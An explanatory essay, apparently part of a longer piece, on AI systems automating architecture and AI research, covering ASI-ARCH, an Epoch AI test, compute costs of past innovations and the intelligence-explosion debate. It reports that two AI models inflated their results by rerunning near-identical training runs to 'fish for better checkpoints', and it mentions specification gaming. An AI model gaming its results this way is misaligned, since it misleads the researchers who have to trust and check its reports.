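Since 2025, researchers have used AI systems to invent and test architectures. An AI system can try far more designs than a person can, but most of its tests have to be small.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system called ASI-ARCH to improve DeltaNet, a relative of the Transformer with a fixed-size memory. A language model proposed each design and wrote its code, and other parts of the system trained the design and analysed the result. The best designs became starting points for new ones. The search ran in three stages.

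| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

At the first stage, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet. Roughly 150 of them advanced, and 105 of those still beat it at 340 million parameters. So most of the improvements that were found in a very small network and then retested survived a 17-fold increase in size.

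The five final designs made modest gains over DeltaNet, beating it by 0.07 to 0.97 percentage points on average across 14 tests. Mamba2, which was designed by people, beat it by 0.34. The designs' average gain was 0.77 points on the eight tests that had guided the search but 0.29 on the six new ones, so some of the apparent progress came from fitting the search to its own tests. Zhao and colleagues treat differences below about 0.5 points as noise in models of similar size. Their tests were different, but by that standard two of the five gains would count as noise.

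ASI-ARCH's scoring didn't reward a steep scaling curve. A design advanced because it did well at 20 million parameters, and larger tests could only remove designs that had already passed. A design like B in the invented example would have failed at the first stage. Xu and colleagues also didn't fit scaling curves to the finalists, so their results don't show whether any of the five gains would grow in a larger model.

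In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an AI agent designed an image-recognition Transformer with an unusual form of attention. It ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, using 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent followed a rule even closer to natural selection, keeping each change that improved the score and reversing any that didn't. It mostly proposed small, safe changes. The researchers attribute this largely to the rule, because an idea that improves the score only after two steps is discarded after the first.

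The resulting network did well on small image collections but fell short of the best designs on the much larger ImageNet. Safdar and Saadeldin observed, among other problems, that choices made at small scale carried over into larger networks. They propose retesting old choices whenever the scale changes. Natural selection in effect does this all the time, but only at the size a brain has already reached.

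Other searches have produced useful results on narrow goals. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), AI agents working on nine measures of language-model efficiency found a wide range of architectural and systems ideas, some of which improved model quality when combined. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable, an Anthropic model, set a record for training a small image classifier. Its method started training on images of 24 by 24 pixels and moved up to the full 32 by 32, a technique already known in image recognition. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that tasks like these are easy to score, whereas much of research is not.

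### Epoch AI's October 2026 test

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

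Comparing results after similar amounts of time, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, which made chance variation look like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A human researcher would have to check every claim such an agent made, and the problem would be worse on a scaling ladder, where a small error at the top rung can change which design is chosen.

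Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to rebuild it after several failed experiments. Implementing a known idea was therefore also difficult. The test covered one training method, not an architecture, and did not measure whether a gain would hold in larger models. Owen and Bye also say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the scores may soon be out of date.

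### How much compute past discoveries took

If the best ideas only show their value in large networks, finding them requires a lot of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute past discoveries used. He listed 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for each one added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper.

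| Innovation | Year of paper | Operations in its experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2016 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |

A quarter of the innovations used almost no compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed no full training run. Among the rest, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold each year. Even so, researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, could have developed about half of the 36 innovations.

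The Transformer was one of the cheaper advances to discover, although its advantage grows with scale. An architecture that improves faster with scale doesn't have to be worse at small scale. If we extend the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the early Transformer and the LSTM, they meet at a few trillion operations, far fewer than any serious experiment uses. The extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the Transformer's inventors didn't need a large budget to see that it was better. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the similar example of the optimizer Muon, which first proved its value in a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style network, where it cut training time by 21%.

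Researchers with small budgets would have had little reason to adopt mixtures of experts or the corrected rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, because neither helped much at small scale.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, which is where the resources spent on finding a scale-dependent idea would appear. They also include only ideas that somebody discovered, so they can't include any designs like B that nobody has tested at a large enough size.

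### Could software progress accelerate without more hardware?

These costs matter to a dispute about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, because better software would make the automated researchers more capable or more numerous, and they would then improve the software further. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each new one takes more effort.

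A simple model shows whether progress speeds up or slows down. Let R be the total research effort so far and S the quality of the software, with S proportional to R^r. Once AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, R grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes about 26% more time, and progress slows down.

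One can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers and conclude that r is probably above 1.

The estimate is open to doubt because computing budgets grew at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues argue that gains of the kind they found require continued investment in compute. If half of the measured growth in efficiency came from running the same inventions on larger budgets, that half would stop with fixed hardware. An r of 1.5 would then become 0.75, turning acceleration into a slowdown. Barnett's figures show that experiments grew too, so some of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to researchers may have come from additional compute. But researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had it. Barnett found that papers from teams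 with more hardware tended to use more operations, which fits either explanation.

Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips would limit the number of experiments and that training each new generation could take months. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. In the invented example, an improvement that cuts the compute both designs need by a factor of ten moves the point where their curves cross from 5.5 × 10^19 operations to 5.5 × 10^18, so a smaller test can find the better design. However, the laboratory's largest training run also becomes ten times more effective, so the gap between the test and the run it has to predict stays the same.

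The limit is tighter if good ideas can be recognised only on higher rungs of the ladder. A hypothetical company with 100,000 H100 chips could run OpenRSI's whole ladder about 670 times a day. If it needed another rung that used 100 times as much compute as the current top one, it could run that rung only about eight times a day. More proposals from automated researchers would not change those figures, but better judgement about which proposals to test would make each run more useful.

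Scale-dependent ideas would still have value if hardware were fixed. A company that already trains at 10^26 operations would get the full benefit of a steeper scaling curve at that scale as soon as it found one. It would lose only the further gains that came each year from growing compute budgets.
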